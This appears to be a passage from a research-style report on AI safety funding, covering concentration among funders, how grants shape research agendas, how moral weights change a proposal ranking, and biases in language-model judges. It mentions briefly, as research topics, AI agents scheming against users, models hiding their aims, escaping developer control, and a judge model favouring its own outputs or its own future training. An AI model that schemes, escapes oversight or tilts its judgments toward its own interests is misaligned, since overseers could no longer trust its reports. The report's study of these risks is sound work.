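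The table leaves out company budgets and most government programmes. Nvidia has promised British researchers computing power that it values at $250 million over five years. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has a pooled fund of more than £27 million, with backers that include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. A US programme run by the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation pays for university research on interpretability and control. Coefficient's share would be much smaller if the table included all safety spending. But a researcher at a small nonprofit can't apply for a share of Anthropic's internal budget, and the American programme is open only to universities, so the table gives a more accurate picture of the funding available to her.

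### How the money reaches the agenda

Whether a funder that pays for most of a field also chooses its research questions depends on how funders and researchers find each other.

The plainest way for a funder to set the agenda is a call for proposals that names topics. Coefficient Giving's spending on technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. In his letter for Coefficient Giving, Alexander Berger attributes the increase partly to a detailed call that set out priority research directions. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving — Description* (2026), an entry that an AI model checked, puts that call at roughly $40 million across 21 research areas. With so many areas to choose from, plenty of applicants were probably already working in one of them, so we can't tell from the increase in spending how many people changed direction.

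It is easier to see what the calls for proposals exclude. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, sought projects that help mitigate catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Its *Project Tailwind*, launched in September, seeks founders of ambitious safety organisations and offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million. Manifund reports that Tailwind automatically filters out submissions unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. This filter is a small automated prioritizer already in use. Before any human reads a proposal, it applies the contested judgment that catastrophic risk should come first. People who accept that judgment will see no harm in the filter, but it would reject a founder who wants to audit the software that landlords use to screen tenants.

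Other funders define the field differently. Macroscopic is interested in the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. The GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin includes AI's gradual effects on human development and social behaviour, and the OpenAI Foundation lists the effects of AI on young people. Tallinn's priorities include speed limits, off-switches and liability laws. So funders' interests are broader than the index suggests, though GTR expects to give only about $10 million a year.

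Most large funders look for projects themselves. The funders in the table that take general applications expect to give about $142 million in 2026, or 8% of the total. The true figure is higher because Coefficient runs open calls and one of its teams takes general applications, but Manifund notes that Coefficient's grants usually start from its own research. Macroscopic doesn't answer most proposals, and Astralis takes no unsolicited requests. A researcher unknown to the funders' staff may therefore have no way to pitch them an excellent idea.

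Coefficient also increasingly creates the organisations it wants to fund. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving. It encourages existing grantees to propose bigger plans. Twelve days after its first conversation with Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for an institute he founded, which will draw mathematicians into AI safety. A typical grant now needs active approval from just one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

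Few people make these choices. Coefficient has 43 grant staff on its AI teams, an average of about $23 million each if they commit $1 billion this year. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post, a new hire would probably move more than $30 million in the first year and plausibly more than $100 million. Tuna defends this trust in individuals by pointing out that grantmakers are closest to the work. She also thinks philanthropy benefits from having fewer constraints than governments, which answer to voters, and companies, which answer to shareholders. Coefficient used that freedom well in its early bet on AI safety, but it also means that people who think the money is going to the wrong problems can't vote anyone out.

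Berger warns against the "strategic funder" trap, in which a foundation believes it has all the answers and treats grantees almost as subcontractors. He prefers that Coefficient keep some of its older approach of funding any project that clears its cost-effectiveness bar, whatever the project's strategy. He acknowledges that seeding organisations to fill gaps Coefficient has identified is in tension with that approach.

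Fellowships work more slowly, and their effects probably last longer, because they influence who becomes a researcher. In 2019, Coefficient's predecessor made its first grant, of $250,000, to what became MATS, then a side project of some people in a Stanford student initiative. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people, accepts 4% to 7% of applicants, and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. The support continued, including $3.4 million in June 2024, recorded in Good Ventures' *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024).

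Constellation, the research centre in Berkeley, has a similar history. It received $3 million for an office that people from roughly 20 organisations used, including some of the funder's own staff, according to Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient). It then received $3.2 million in general support (Open Philanthropy, *Constellation General Support*) and $16.75 million for research, workshops, residencies and fellowships (Good Ventures, *Constellation — Programmatic Activities and Operating Expenses*, 2024). Constellation claims in *Astra Fellowship* that more than 80% of the fellowship's first cohort work full-time in AI safety.

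All ten raters for *TASTE*, Anthropic's test of research judgment, came from MATS and Constellation, both Coefficient grantees. Redwood, another grantee, wrote some of the proposals the test was based on. Nobody at Coefficient told the raters what to prefer. But anyone who trained a prioritizer on their judgments and then added Coefficient's grants as independent evidence would be counting some of the same influence twice.

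The funder did not design all this. MATS was other people's idea, and it matches participants with mentors who have their own research interests. The 80% figure is also weak evidence of the fellowship's effect, since a programme that rejects 19 applicants in 20 can pick people who would have entered the field anyway. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would show how much the fellowship changed their careers and topics.

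There is less evidence that applicants guess what the funder wants. Organisations have asked in strategy meetings what Coefficient would think of a plan, as one would expect when a single decision can determine whether they survive. Nobody has counted how often the answer changed the plan. Funders also react to what grantees say in public. In October 2026, SFF withdrew its support for one researcher over public statements it found objectionable, and its managers do not want to recommend work that would foreseeably coarsen the public debate on AI. Other applicants will have noticed the withdrawal, whatever its merits.

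### Would several large funders be better?

Some people who advise donors argue that two organisations the size of Coefficient would be better than one twice as large. They compare the present situation to a monopsony, a market with one buyer. They think the number of funders matters less than whether anyone else could become a grantee's main supporter if the largest funder left, and they believe many of Coefficient's grantees have no such alternative.

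They see several dangers in relying on one main funder. An organisation's survival can depend on one grantmaker's judgment, and that grantmaker's blind spots become the field's. A scandal or a loss of money at the main funder hurts everyone at once, as the collapse of the FTX Foundation did, although that foundation provided a fairly small share of the funding. One funder is also unlikely to be good at funding both $100,000 experiments and $100 million institutions. Smaller funders tend to follow the main funder's view of which problems deserve attention, so even their money isn't fully independent. Advisers who would gain business from new foundations have an interest in this conclusion, but that doesn't weaken the argument about blind spots.

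Some organisations do not depend on a single funder. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Schmidt Sciences and SFF alongside Coefficient as principal supporters of the research organisation FAR.AI. It could presumably survive losing one of them, though in a smaller form.

There are practical objections to having more funders. Experienced grantmakers are rare, so a new foundation might poach them from Coefficient, and people from the same few places would bring the same opinions. New foundations would probably make worse grants at first. They would also duplicate administration, and two of them might unknowingly fund the same project. Defenders of new foundations reply that the money may soon exceed what any single organisation can spend well, so the alternative to a clumsy new foundation could be money that sits unused. Coefficient itself says it is limited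 mainly by staff time. On hiring, defenders point to the 260,000 or so aid workers who recently lost their jobs, many of whom know how to judge a grant and have never worked in effective altruism.

The most serious objection is that the most optimistic funder decides. When several funders can each act alone, a harmful project needs only one mistaken supporter. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, and in AI safety it could mean, for example, that somebody pays for a study that mostly teaches people how to remove a model's safeguards. If each of n funders would wrongly approve a harmful project with probability q, and they judge independently, the chance that it gets money is

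P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Good projects that most funders overlook benefit from the same arithmetic. Suppose each funder approves a given harmful project 5% of the time and a good one 60% of the time.

| Arrangement | Harmful project gets money | Good project gets money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One funder | 5% | 60% |
| Five funders, any one can pay | 23% | 99% |
| Five funders, at least two must approve | 2% | 91% |

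With these invented numbers, five funders who compare notes beat the single funder on both counts, which is roughly what advocates of a handful of large, professional foundations have in mind. But this result depends on the funders making independent judgments. If all five hired from the same fellowships and asked the same prioritizer for a ranking, they would make the same mistakes, and the results would be close to those in the first row of the table. A shared prioritizer could therefore undo the benefit of new funders without anyone noticing, because the number of foundations would stay the same.

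SFF has tried comparing assessments with others in a limited way. It asked a panel of nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposals whose benefits and harms were in dispute, but the panel could not approve or veto any of them. One of the panel's four publicly named members is FAR.AI, which SFF and Coefficient both support, so the panel was not fully independent of the funders.

### Money that depends on AI shares

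New funders are likely to come mainly from the AI companies themselves. Anthropic's planned stock market listing should eventually let founders, employees and early investors turn their shares into donations, and the recruitment post mentions dozens of philanthropists who hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over several years. Coefficient is preparing for this money but says it is unclear how much will arrive or when. So far, less has arrived than the publicity might suggest. In an earlier edition of the bulletin, posted on the LessWrong forum as *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the compiler observed that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time.

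The OpenAI Foundation is therefore the first large test. It has the most obvious conflict of interest of any funder, because it has a stake in OpenAI and Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the team that makes its AI grants. Manifund could find only three named people on that team and no way for outsiders to apply. On paper the foundation makes philanthropy much less concentrated, and it accounts for about two-fifths of the fall in the index between 2025 and 2026. It would also widen the range of topics, since it is one of the few funders that names a present harm. A study of how chatbots affect teenagers, for example, would fit its published priorities but would probably fail Tailwind's filter.

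Suppose a foundation owns $10 billion of shares in one AI company and gives away $250 million a year. If a study it paid for lowered the company's value by 1%, the foundation would lose $100 million, or 40% of a year's grants. Even managers who cared only about the public might hesitate to fund such a study, because the loss would leave less money for future research. They would have no such reason to avoid studies that might embarrass a competitor.

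AI companies have nevertheless funded research into their own faults. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, lists 11 recipients of more than $5 million. One of them, Apollo Research, was to build monitors that catch AI agents scheming against their users. Developers want such monitors too, so the grant doesn't show how the fund would have treated a proposal to measure how many users a product had harmed. Manifund thinks the fund is winding down.

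Funders can reduce the conflict in two ways. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Coefficient announced in October that, when it and Good Ventures invest in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, they will by default give their shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets. The arrangement is clever because the charity that gains if the company prospers has no say over AI research. It doesn't cover shares owned by the other donors Coefficient advises, and this gap will matter more as more of those donors come from AI companies.

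Funders can also depend on the same share prices. If ten foundations all held shares in the same two AI companies, their budgets would fall together if investors lost faith in AI, even if the foundations had separate boards and strategies. The worst time could be just after a serious accident, when share prices would be lowest and safety research most urgent.

### What a prioritizer would learn from past grants

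Past grants make attractive training data because they are real decisions with money behind them, and Manifund's Trace database already covers more than 4,900 of them, worth $3.5 billion. Berger reports that Coefficient's staff have begun to share AI tools, built on Claude, for writing up grants and calculating cost-effectiveness. A system that scores proposals would not be a big step from there.

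A prioritizer trained on past grants would learn different preferences depending on how its developers weighted the grants. Manifund gives 2025 grant counts for five funders, which made 511 grants in total. Coefficient made 232 of them (45%) and gave 72% of all the money in the table. Manifund made 144 (28%) with about 1% of the money. In 2026, BlueDot made nearly 1,250 grants averaging a little over $7,000, most of them small sums for short projects. If every grant counted as one example, the prioritizer would mostly learn BlueDot's preferences. If developers weighted grants by dollars, it would mostly learn Coefficient's, and a single $160 million grant would outweigh everything BlueDot gave away.

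The size of a grant is also a poor measure of how good the research is. Coefficient is short of staff time, so it favours organisations that can absorb large sums per hour of a grantmaker's work. A cheap study by two sociologists might take as long to vet as a new laboratory, and so never be considered. The prioritizer's data would show that nobody funded such studies, but not why. The public lists also leave out several of Coefficient's biggest recent commitments, including the one to Resolution.

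Data on rejected proposals is also mostly missing, because a funder that seeks out its own grantees never receives the proposals it would have turned down. Open rounds provide more of this data. Manifund's grantmaking.ai round received 581 applications and funded 33 of them with $1 million. Reviewers had endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed projects got no money. A model trained to separate funded from unfunded proposals would learn to rank those projects with the ones that reviewers had screened out. Developers could avoid that if funders published the reviewers' verdicts along with the final decisions, with applicants' consent.

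An experiment could test how much of the agenda comes from funders' calls for proposals. A foundation would randomly divide a large group of researchers into three. One group would get a call listing specific topics, another would get an open invitation from the same foundation, and the third would get that open invitation without the foundation's name. If the open invitations drew good proposals on a much wider range of subjects, the lists narrow the field. If the first two groups sent similar proposals and the third sent different ones, researchers are guessing what the funder wants, and an open call alone would not stop that. If all three groups proposed the same things, the agenda comes from somewhere else, perhaps from training or from what the companies publish, and breaking up the funders would change little.

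The second experiment would test the prioritizer by training it once on all the grants and again without Coefficient's, then comparing how the two versions ranked the same new proposals. Its developers would need to repeat this with other large slices of the data removed, since losing most of the training examples would change any ranking somewhat. If removing Coefficient's grants changed the top of the list no more than removing an equal amount of other money, the funders largely agree, and concentration matters less for the ranking than the 72% share suggests. If it changed the list far more, the rankings would mostly reflect the judgment of a few dozen people, and the system would not give funders a second opinion independent of Coefficient's.

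## How much the weight on present or catastrophic harm changes a ranking

Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind filters out every proposal unrelated to catastrophic risk, which gives present harm a weight of zero. Most developers would choose a less extreme weight, since few people think either kind of harm doesn't matter at all. But two moderate weights can still produce opposite rankings.

### Three proposals and one weight

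Suppose raters score three proposals out of ten for how much each would reduce catastrophic risk and how much it would reduce present harm. Each total below is a weighted sum, with a weight of w, between 0 and 1, on catastrophic risk and 1 − w on present harm. Proposal X scores 9 on catastrophic risk and 2 on present harm, so its total is 9w + 2(1 − w), or 2 + 7w.

| Proposal | Catastrophic risk | Present harm | Total |
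| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X, a test for models that hide their aims | 9 | 2 | 2 + 7w |
| Y, a way to spot chatbot users in distress | 3 | 8 | 8 − 5w |
| Z, a defence against instructions hidden in documents | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Y leads when w is below 0.40, Z leads from 0.40 to 0.57, and X leads above that. A developer who chose 0.35 would rank the proposals Y, Z, X, and one who chose 0.60 would reverse that order, though both weights could be called moderate. Equal weights aren't neutral either. At 0.5, Z beats the others by half a point, although it comes first on neither kind of harm.

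The ratings matter as much as the weight. If raters had rated Z 5 on both scales, it would not lead at any weight, because at every weight X or Y totals at least 5.5. One point on each scale therefore decides whether Z ever leads, and the experienced raters in Anthropic's *TASTE* test often disagreed about which of two proposals was better.

### A tie at 4 in 10 million

A developer could drop ratings and count expected deaths instead. Suppose one project would prevent 400 deaths from chatbots' medical advice. Another would slightly lower the chance of a disaster that kills a billion people. They tie when

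reduction in chance = 400 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 0.0000004

or 4 in 10 million.

Nobody can measure a change that small. If the disaster had a 10% chance of happening, a standard randomised trial of the project would need roughly nine trillion worlds in each group to detect the difference. In practice somebody guesses the size of the change, and an error of a factor of ten in that guess determines the ranking.

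Rating projects on a ten-point scale hides this problem, because the disaster project can't score more than ten however many people it might save. Expected deaths have no such limit. Developers choose between these scales before they set any weight, and that choice may affect the ranking more than the weight does.

### What 53 experts ranked first

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) ranked technical research on AI safety by expert opinion in *Expert Survey*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They listed 105 research areas and invited 515 researchers, many of whom had written key papers in those areas. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 took part. Each chose the broad categories they knew best and rated the areas within them from 1 to 5 on two scales.

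Respondents rated importance by how strongly they agreed that solving an area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. They rated tractability by how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25.

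| Rank | Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
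| 4 | Monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 44 | Access control and secure interfaces | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |

The top five would mostly please people who put catastrophic risk first, but the importance scale doesn't obviously favour them. Its threshold of 100 deaths is low enough to include many present harms, and it gives no extra credit for preventing extinction. It does disadvantage research on discrimination, because discrimination can ruin many lives without killing anyone or costing $10 billion.

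The choice of respondents probably mattered more. O'Brien and colleagues left out any area with fewer than three ratings on either scale, which removed 29 of the 105, including all 20 under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. These areas were left out because too few experts rated them, not because experts judged them unimportant. O'Brien and colleagues had approached roughly equal numbers of specialists across the categories, and later contacted 45 more people to fill the gaps, but the replies were still uneven. Of the 43 respondents who described their background, 84% named machine learning or computer science as their main expertise. If three fairness researchers had rated one of the missing areas 4 on both scales, it would have tied for 19th place.

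Forecasting new abilities is no more secure in first place. Only three people rated its importance, and all of them gave it a 5. A fourth person who gave it a 2 would have lowered its promise score to 18.06 and dropped it to a tie for eighth. O'Brien and colleagues describe the results as directional.

The $10 million in the tractability question also affected the ranking. Access control tied for third on importance but came 44th overall, because raters doubted that so little money would achieve much. A government with $1 billion could reasonably start with access control, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that governments fund such areas. A prioritizer that learned from the promise scores alone would give large funders a ranking made for a small one.

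### Agreement without scores

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) collects expert priorities without scoring them. It came out of an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Its writers began with existing research agendas, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, so the draft already contained company priorities when participants commented on it. The writers then revised it in response to those comments.

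More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the next edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), including staff of American and Chinese AI companies, government institutes, universities and civil society groups. The report sorts its priorities into seven policy areas: cyber misuse, biological and chemical weapons, child safety and image-based abuse, mental health and consumer protection, AI agents in the economy, open-weight models, and loss of control. It adds a branch of research on "societal resilience", or preparing society for the failures and misuse that prevention doesn't stop.

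The document lists fake nude images of real people and suicides linked to chatbots alongside loss of human control, without weighting them against each other. That makes it easy to agree on but hard to use as a ranking, since a funder with money for two of the seven areas would have to supply the weights. Because the writers looked for broad consensus, a priority that one group held strongly and others doubted was less likely to survive. None of the seven areas is about discrimination. A conference with more researchers on hiring or policing software would probably have added one that was, or failed to reach agreement.

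In their entry on child safety, Casper and colleagues describe the science as comparatively mature and say the field lacks common standards, adoption and safeguards that people can't easily remove. A prioritizer that ranks research by how much it would discover could put child safety near the bottom while abuse continued to grow. Giving present harm more weight wouldn't help much, because most of the work that would protect children isn't research.

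### When 272 experts rank the risks

The largest recent exercise, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), ranks risks instead of research. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in up to three rounds between September and November 2025. Following the Delphi method, experts in the later rounds saw the group's anonymous ratings and reasons and could revise their own. They rated severity only for risks they claimed to know about, by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm for the next five years.

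In a scenario where governments and organisations did nothing new about AI, three risks tied for first at 3.49 out of 5: dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics (developers racing one another), and weapons and cyberattacks. Concentration of power followed at 3.47 and false information at 3.44. Only 0.05 points separate first from fifth, so their order means very little.

The severity scale itself weighs different kinds of harm against each other. Level 3, "substantial", covers 1 to 99 casualties, financial losses of $1 million to $100 million, and "widespread to institutionalized discrimination". Level 5, "catastrophic", covers more than a million deaths, losses of at least $100 billion, and oppression on a global scale. The scale therefore treats institutionalised discrimination as about as bad as a few dozen casualties. Many people would disagree, in both directions, but a reader who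 saw only the final ranking would not know that anyone had made the comparison. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the examples at each level may not be equivalent.

The ranking also depended on the question asked. Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, came 8th out of 24 when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, but 20th when risks were ranked by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks were more salient to people outside their own field, or that experts cared about things the severity scale left out. The difference in rank could determine whether a prioritizer recommends studying the problems of people harmed by chatbots.

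Assumptions about the future had a similar effect. The experts thought that if governments and companies took pragmatic, cost-effective measures, the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics would fall from about 17% to 7%. The chance from environmental harm would still be 12%, the same as from dangerous capabilities. So a developer who expects these measures to work should rank environmental harm above competitive dynamics, even if they use the same weights as a developer who doesn't.

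The choice of experts could have changed these results too. Nearly 80% lived in Europe or North America, and Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. The researchers also didn't ask how easily research could reduce each risk, so a funder who copied the list would spend most on the worst problems, including any that research can't help with.

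### Does talk of extinction lower concern about present harms?

Critics who put present harms first often say that giving catastrophic risk more weight must take attention away from those harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks their argument into steps and finds each one doubtful. The argument requires that talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, and that the extra hype draws attention away from harms AI already causes. But the success of ChatGPT, for instance, could have attracted investment first, and the investment could then have prompted the warnings.

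Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how news headlines about AI affect ordinary people's opinions. In three online experiments in 2024, they recruited 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

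People who read about threats to humanity rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but their concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple testing. The third and largest experiment didn't reproduce the drop, and every group in it thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

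This is good evidence against the claim that a few alarming headlines make people stop caring about bias or job losses. It is weak evidence about the effects of years of coverage, and weaker still about funding. People can worry more about two things at once, but money spent on one project can't be spent on another. The participants also don't allocate research money. They thought immediate harms more likely, yet Tailwind still excludes projects that address only those harms, so public concern evidently doesn't control that budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

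Researchers could test the effect on funding by giving grant staff a real budget to divide among proposals like X, Y and Z. Half the staff would first read a report on extinction risk, and the other half a report on an unrelated subject. If the first group gave more to X and less to Y than the second, that would suggest that talk of extinction draws money away from work on present harms, an effect Hoes and Gilardi's method couldn't detect. But the extinction report might also persuade donors to give more in total, which the experiment wouldn't measure because its budget is fixed.

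### Separate budgets and other ways around one scale

A single ranking is unstable because the money goes to whichever proposals rank first. Suppose a foundation has $10 million and receives ten proposals rated like X and ten rated like Y, each costing $1 million. It funds all ten Y proposals at a weight of 0.49 and all ten X proposals at 0.51. Nobody's moral views are precise enough to justify moving the whole budget over a difference of 0.02.

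The foundation could keep a small change in moral weights from redirecting its whole $10 million by giving each moral view its own budget. People who put catastrophic risk first would rank proposals by their own standard and spend 51% of the money, and people who put present harms first would do the same with 49%. Raising one view's weight from 49% to 51% would then move only $200,000. Coefficient Giving has described a version of this approach as worldview diversification.

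Separate budgets also help with concerns that a common scale can't represent. Saeri and colleagues asked experts about the welfare of AI systems, but none of the ten kinds of harm on their severity scale included suffering by AI systems. Experts struggled with the question, and the researchers left the answers out of their main figures. On a single scale, that concern would have received a low score because the scale had no category for it. With their own budget, people who take the concern seriously could judge proposals by their own criteria.

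Separate budgets can neglect compromises. Z would be nobody's first choice, because the catastrophic-risk budget would fund X and the present-harm budget would fund Y. Yet X and Y together score 12 on catastrophic risk and 10 on present harm, while two proposals like Z would score 12 on both. If ratings can be added up, both sides should jointly fund two proposals like Z, since one side gains and the other loses nothing. The managers of separate budgets would therefore need to look for such deals together. Someone must also decide which views deserve a budget and how large each budget is, so people who disagree about the weight would still disagree about how to divide the money.

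Reserved minimum shares are a milder version. The foundation could guarantee each kind of work $2 million and spend the other $6 million according to the ranking. At a weight of 0.49 it would fund eight Y proposals and two X proposals, and at 0.51 the reverse. The ranking still matters, but one person's choice between 0.49 and 0.51 no longer decides whether a field gets any funding. A reserved share can fund weak proposals when few good ones arrive, so the foundation should set a minimum standard and carry unspent money over to the next year. Reserved shares also reveal gaps, since O'Brien and colleagues could not have published a ranking without fairness research if they had needed to fill a share for it.

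Developers can also keep the single scale and report the range of weights under which each proposal ranks first, to show how much the result depends on the weight. Y ranks first from 0 to 0.40, Z from 0.40 to 0.57 and X from 0.57 to 1, so for a funder who accepts the ratings, the choice depends entirely on the moral disagreement. A fourth proposal with ratings of 7 and 7 would rank first from 0.20 to 0.71, and most people could support it without settling that disagreement. For expected deaths, the equivalent is the break-even point. A funder who learns that the disaster project must lower the risk by at least 4 in 10 million to break even can ask whether anyone has a reason to believe that it does.

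### Which disagreements evidence could shrink

Disagreements about whether a line of research will work are the easiest to reduce. O'Brien and colleagues' respondents disagreed most about AI systems whose safety people could verify from their design, and least about how to detect abilities that models hide or that nobody has measured. A funder could pay for small pilot projects in the disputed area and have reviewers check after two years whether they had made measurable progress, which is what respondents had to predict in the tractability question.

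Counting can also settle much of the disagreement about present harms. If the 400 deaths in the example came from bad medical advice, researchers could compare hospital records with chatbot logs and find that the true figure was 40 or 4,000. Saeri and colleagues likewise distinguish largely factual disputes about who is exposed to a risk from largely moral ones about who should be responsible for it.

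Estimates of catastrophe will probably narrow much less. In Saeri and colleagues' study, experts diverged most on the chance of the worst outcomes, especially those with no past record. They gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, whereas the forecasting tournaments that the study cites gave figures of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The gap is partly due to definitions, since one tournament counted only events with at least 800 million deaths, while the experts' threshold was a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. But even the tournament figures differ by a factor of 35. To match the 400 lives, the disaster project would have to remove one part in 8,750 of the risk if the risk is 0.35%, but one part in 250 if it is 0.01%. Forecasters could test themselves on nearer events, such as whether a model will escape its developer's control within a year,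 and funders could give more weight to those who did well. That would help with the larger differences, though it would never confirm a figure of 4 in 10 million.

Evidence for Kasirzadeh's idea that present harms can build up into a catastrophe could change a ranking even if no one's values changed. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes a similar argument and calls for estimates of the likelihoods involved. Suppose such research convinced raters that neglecting distressed chatbot users weakens society's ability to cope with a crisis, and they raised Y's catastrophic-risk rating from 3 to 5. Z would then not lead at any weight, and Y would lead at any weight up to 0.60. Two developers who disagreed over whether the weight should be 0.45 or 0.55 would both have chosen Z before the change and would both choose Y after it.

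## Does the model add preferences of its own?

People choose the weights, proposals and raters behind a ranking, but in most current prioritizers a language model does some or all of the judging, and it may tilt the scores in a direction none of them chose. The tilt could be an accidental habit, such as rewarding a certain prose style, or a lean toward the company that made the model. It could also be a preference about the model's own training or future, which would matter most in alignment science, where much of the research is meant to change or restrain models like the judge. "Preference" here implies nothing about feelings and means only that the scores consistently depend on what a project would bring about, regardless of how it is worded.

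There is plenty of evidence for habits, some for a lean toward the maker, and very little for preferences about the model's own future.

### Habits of AI judges

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a conference with AI authors and AI reviewers. The study took 100 real submissions to the ICLR conference and had DeepSeek models write 100 competing papers on the same keywords. The AI authors predicted their results instead of running experiments. The AI reviewers still accepted 78% of the AI papers and 49% of the human ones. When two papers shared keywords, the AI paper scored higher 66% of the time and the human paper 26%.

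Human annotators then compared the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps. They preferred the human paper in 57% of judgments and the AI paper in 33%. Fifteen pairs is a small sample, and the pairs with the largest gaps are the ones where the AI reviewer was most likely to be wrong. The AI reviewers still favored AI papers when Li and colleagues switched to models from three other makers, though all of these models are now old.

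Style is part of the explanation. When a model polished 40% of the text of human papers without changing the content, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 out of 10. The other part is more troubling for alignment science, where much of the work is finding faults. Human papers whose abstracts used more words about bias, risk, attacks or limitations got lower scores, while AI papers with more of these words got higher ones, apparently because they framed the subject positively. A model that scored proposals this way would mark down one that bluntly predicts a safeguard will fail and reward one that promises an improvement.

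AI already writes some conference reviews, whether or not the organisers want it to. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared 9,000 AI-written reviews from ICLR 2026 with 9,000 human ones. The AI reviews gave an average score of 4.43, against 4.13 for the human reviews, and emphasised different strengths and weaknesses. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), models from three developers reviewed 300 submissions to the same conference. Google's Gemini was the most generous, including to some papers that the conference rejected. None of the three reproduced the difference that human reviewers saw between ordinary accepted papers and the few chosen for talks. That is a serious weakness in a prioritizer, since funders mostly need help choosing among the strongest proposals.

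*LitReview Arena* (2026) found a much larger distortion. Experts ranked human-written literature reviews first, but an AI judge rated them 310 Elo for overall usefulness, against 2490 for GPT-5.2's reviews. Under the standard Elo formula, the human reviews would win about one match in 280,000 against GPT-5.2's. The judge was a Qwen model from Alibaba, so it was not favouring its own maker's work.

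Models do also favour their own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models from four makers answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then rank all eight answers to each question without seeing who wrote them. For each answer they calculated

bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

Every judge ranks the same answers, so comparing their rankings cancels out differences in answer quality. If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the bias is 2 places. The average bias was 1.22 places, and all eight models favoured their own answers.

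A model could favor its own answers because they fit its general preferences, not because they are its own. For example, a model that favors complete answers will write them and also rank them high. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the models' names, the bias fell slightly instead of growing, which supports this explanation.

Studies closer to research judging find less favouritism. *Re-Search* (2026) uses a questioning game to study how models develop ideas. Each of its three judges rated its own model family 0.17 to 0.33 points higher than the other judges did, but this was a much smaller effect than general leniency, as one judge rated all models about 1.2 points higher than the others did. *IdeaScientist* (2026) compared AI judges with two human experts on 50 research proposals. A small Qwen model favoured its own family negligibly, and Claude 4.8 favoured its own more. The best AI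 judges agreed with the experts' average about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

Models' favouritism toward their own ideas seems to disappear when the question has a checkable answer. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models how much each of 288 ideas would change a measured score, then ran the experiments. Three of the five had written the ideas, and their forecasts for their own ideas were only 0.01 standard deviations higher than the other models' forecasts for the same ideas (margin of error −0.06 to +0.08).

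Some of the favouritism in earlier studies may also have been guesswork. A model that can't solve a problem may be unable to judge answers to it, and so vote for its own wrong answer by chance. To account for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, compared how often each judge voted for its own wrong answer with how often it voted for another model's equally wrong one. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained. Two of the larger models still favoured themselves by about 20 percentage points on a test of general knowledge.

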